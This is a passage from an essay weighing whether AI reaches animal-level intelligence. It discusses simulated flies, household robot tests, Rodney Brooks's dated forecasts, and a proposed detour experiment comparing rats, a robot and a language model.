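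The legs also resisted a push, and a dark disc growing on one side set off a take-off signal in the male. But neither fly could stand up, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air. To make them walk, he had to add an engineered controller, which three kinds of neuron in the connectome could steer. He also rebuilt another group's simulated fly that had seemed to navigate by smell, and found that the navigation came from a hand-written rule and the network supplied only a single number.

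These failures don't show that a fly's wiring is insufficient for walking, because the model treats every neuron as the same simple unit and relies on guesses for the strength of each connection. If someone produced an artificial fly that passed the fly's embodied Turing test with nothing added, an artificial system would have reached animal level for one species. That wouldn't be evidence that language models are capable of the same, but it would support Moravec's view that much of an animal's skill lies in structure that evolution built.

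### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Household challenges are easier to judge. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a robot should enter an ordinary house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the machine, the coffee and a mug and working out the buttons. Ellefsen's joke asks for a hundred homes, and the number is more useful than it sounds. If a robot succeeds in all *n* homes, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is at least the value of *p* for which

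*p*ⁿ = 0.05

If a system succeeds in all ten of ten homes, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about one failure in four attempts. If it succeeds in all hundred of a hundred homes, that lower bound rises to 97 per cent.

In LeCun's version, the robot must clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher on its first attempt. Either test is meaningful only if someone other than the company chooses the homes and nobody controls the robot remotely. A vision-language-action model that passed in a hundred homes would refute LeCun's view that such models are a dead end for robots. If robots could pass only by planning with a world model, his opponents would have to concede that mapping pictures to movements isn't enough.

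Brooks could accept either result, since a camera can see most of what matters when a robot lifts a plate. Taking a set of keys out of a full bag would be a fair test of his argument, because a camera would see much less. No cat could pass any of these tests, so a robot that did would be better than a cat at housework, but the tests wouldn't show whether it could hunt as well as a cat.

In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) suggest a quicker test, in which a judge interacts with a robot for one minute and decides whether a person is controlling it. This measures how convincing the robot's reactions are, but it can't measure independence, because a robot that fools the judge for a minute may still need human help an hour later.

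### Brooks's dated predictions

Another way to test a position is to check its supporters' predictions. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts and promised to review it every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. The table combines his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) with the review he published in July.

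| Forecast | Not before | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 (but by 2027) | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of one major US city | 2032 | Waymo has had something close in San Francisco since 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Five cities in 2025, ten planned for 2026 |
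| Conversational agent with long-term memory | 2023 in the laboratory, 2025 in use | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in the laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | 2026 in the laboratory, 2030 on sale | No demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
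| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (but by 2040, he hopes) | Open |
| AI with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks has already marked the three 2028 forecasts as correct. He reasons that Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in 2027 alone to prove the taxi forecast wrong. His robot forecasts have been right so far and, if anything, too optimistic.

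A forecast of this form is safer than it looks, because it can't fail if the event never happens. He also gives no probabilities and judges the results himself. His hardest case is San Francisco, where he doesn't count Waymo's service as driverless because people advise the cars remotely. Yet he does count remotely assisted taxis towards the fifty cities. If he applied that looser standard to San Francisco, his forecast would be eight years too pessimistic.

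He has a fair reason to care about the remote workers who help the cars. In late 2025 an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a lorry outside his house that had a pallet hanging off the back. He blocked the car by walking towards it, and he thinks a remote worker eventually turned it round. He thinks the figure to track is how often people intervene, which the companies don't publish.

Brooks's mouse forecast bears most directly on animal-level AI, but it is the least clear. He explains "ongoing existence" as a life in which no day repeats another, and says each day is a repeat for current systems. An agent that keeps notes from one day to the next already avoids some of this repetition. Until Brooks specifies how much of a mouse's memory a system would need, the two sides could disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

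### Forecasts on the other side

Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that were common among major executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true. He chose the forecasts, so the selection may favor him, but the record is still very poor. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive announced that the company would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November, the company planned to double its fleet from 30 to 60.

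The chief executive of one humanoid robot company has forecast robots in 10 per cent of US households, or about 13 million, by 2030. Brooks blames such forecasts partly on "exponentialism", the assumption that rapid growth will continue, and partly on underestimating how long it takes to deploy a machine. Levine's forecast is more careful and a better one to test against Brooks's. Levine gives a median estimate of about five years, or 2030, for a robot that can run a household, whereas Brooks expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" next to human ones beyond 2036.

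In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus agrees with Brooks and expects home robots this year to be "all demo and very little product". In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also made a bet on ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing a large program without bugs. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A system could do all ten at a computer, so the result will be some evidence about pattern recognition but not about whether AI can match a rat's cognition.

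### Rules for a fair comparison

Ying and colleagues wrote their rules for comparing machines with people, but the rules suit animals too. They argue that the standard should be what real subjects do, in a sample large enough for others to reproduce, rather than what the designer considers correct. To show why, they gave 117 people questions from nine well-known AI tests. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. They agreed 45 per cent of the time on whether a remark is supportive, which is worse than guessing.

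A comparison should also record how much subjects vary, how sure they are and which mistakes they make. The task should resemble something from ordinary life.

### A detour for rats, a robot and a language model

A detour task shows how these rules would work. Suppose the subject starts in a box and sees a dish of food a metre away through wire mesh. Gaps on the left and right of the box lead into corridors that bend round to the dish, but a board blocks one corridor. The subject can see the board through the mesh but not from the gaps, so it has to turn away from the food and choose a corridor from memory. The subjects are rats, a wheeled robot in the same arena, and a language model that controls a simulated body in an exact copy of the arena.

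The rats, the robot and the model all need the same information. Laboratory rats have poor eyesight. At one metre, a pair of light and dark stripes looks grey to them if the pair is less than about 1.7 centimetres wide, so the board and mesh must be coarse, and software blurs the camera pictures to match. Rats also see almost all the way round, so the robot and the model get panoramic video. Sealed dishes of food around the arena mask the smell, and a contact signal stands in for whiskers. The simulation pauses while the model thinks, because the test measures planning, not speed.

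Much of the evidence from the Animal-AI arena is unreliable because the machines' steering was crude. In this test, a separate program moves each machine to any visible spot it selects. Before testing begins, each subject must reach a dish in an empty arena in 19 of 20 attempts.

Neither the rats nor the AI systems train on the task. The rats know the dish but have never encountered mesh or boards, and the developers finish their systems before an outside team designs the corridors. Each rat has a single trial, and each run of an AI system starts with no memory of the others. The test can't equalize earlier experience, because a language model has been trained on text about detour experiments and a rat has inherited a brain shaped by evolution. The result therefore compares what the subjects can do now, not how well they learn.

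A computer chooses the open side at random, varies which side the dish is nearer to and scores the trials, so no experimenter can give hints. There are four conditions:

- **One board.** A board closes one corridor and the other is empty.
- **Two boards.** The second corridor also contains a board, but it lies flat against the wall and leaves the way open.
- **Curtain.** A curtain hides the far ends of both corridors, so the subject can't see which is closed.
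- **No mesh.** The food is straight ahead with nothing in the way.

The table shows how often an ideal follower of each strategy would choose the open corridor, and what it would do without the mesh.

| Strategy | One board | Two boards | Curtain | No mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out where each corridor leads | 100% | 100% | 50% | Goes straight |
| Avoids boards | 100% | 50% | 50% | Goes straight |
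| Follows a smell or draught | 100% | 100% | 100% | Goes straight |
| Takes the gap nearer the food | 50% | 50% | 50% | Goes straight |
| Repeats a memorised detour | 50% | 50% | 50% | Goes round |

Only the first strategy produces the top row. Researchers should also test a simple program that heads for the food and slides sideways when stuck. If it matches the rats, the task doesn't measure planning.

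With 40 subjects in each condition, 26 correct choices would be enough to rule out guessing, since luck alone would produce at least that many only about 4 per cent of the time. A difference between rats and the model is harder to establish. If 32 of 40 rats and 24 of 40 model runs chose correctly, the 20-point gap would be only twice its standard error, so detecting a smaller gap would take more subjects. Rats that never leave the box are counted separately, because they may not be hungry.

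None of the people in this dispute has commented on such a design, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: language models can't predict what actions do | Rats do well with two boards, and the model is near 50% | The model matches the rats in all four conditions |
| Hinton and Brown: the models understand, if imperfectly | The model does about as well as the rats | The model stays near 50% with two boards, even with a map in text |
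| Mitchell and Marcus: success depends on familiar patterns | The model does well with one board, then drops with two or goes round when there is no mesh | The model's scores don't drop |

The text map is included to distinguish poor visual perception from poor planning, as it did when GPT-4o retraced a route much better from a map made of text characters than from pictures. If the model succeeds in simulation but the robot fails in the real arena, the cause is probably the robot's sensors or body. No prediction follows from Brooks's argument, because the task requires no manual dexterity.

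The rats might also fail, and the only way to find out is to test them. Rats seldom took the shortcut in repeats of Tolman's sunburst maze, and most species do badly at some task that looks easy to people. If the rats did fail, the claim that AI falls short of a rat would be unsupported for this ability.

### Why behaviour can't settle whose goals they are

No version of this experiment would persuade Jaeger, or Barandiaran and Almendros, that the language model wanted the food. On their view, a rat has goals because it has to keep rebuilding a body that could fall apart. Two systems could differ in this respect yet behave identically in every test, so tests that score only behaviour cannot distinguish them. Ying and colleagues mention a similar argument about intelligence made by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that a machine could produce human-like answers without any real thought behind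 them.

Even a perfect emulation of a fly would leave the matter open. The emulated fly would extend its proboscis to simulated sugar, but the sugar wouldn't repair anything, and the program would run just as well without it. Those who require a living body need evidence about how a system is made and maintained. A machine that produced its own parts and broke down permanently when it failed to find energy would be a serious candidate for them, even if its behavior were no more intelligent than a bacterium's.

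Behaviour does matter on other accounts, and for Dennett it is nearly all the evidence there could be. Shea requires an agent's goals to fit together, which researchers could test by giving one system two conflicting jobs and seeing whether it settles on a single course.
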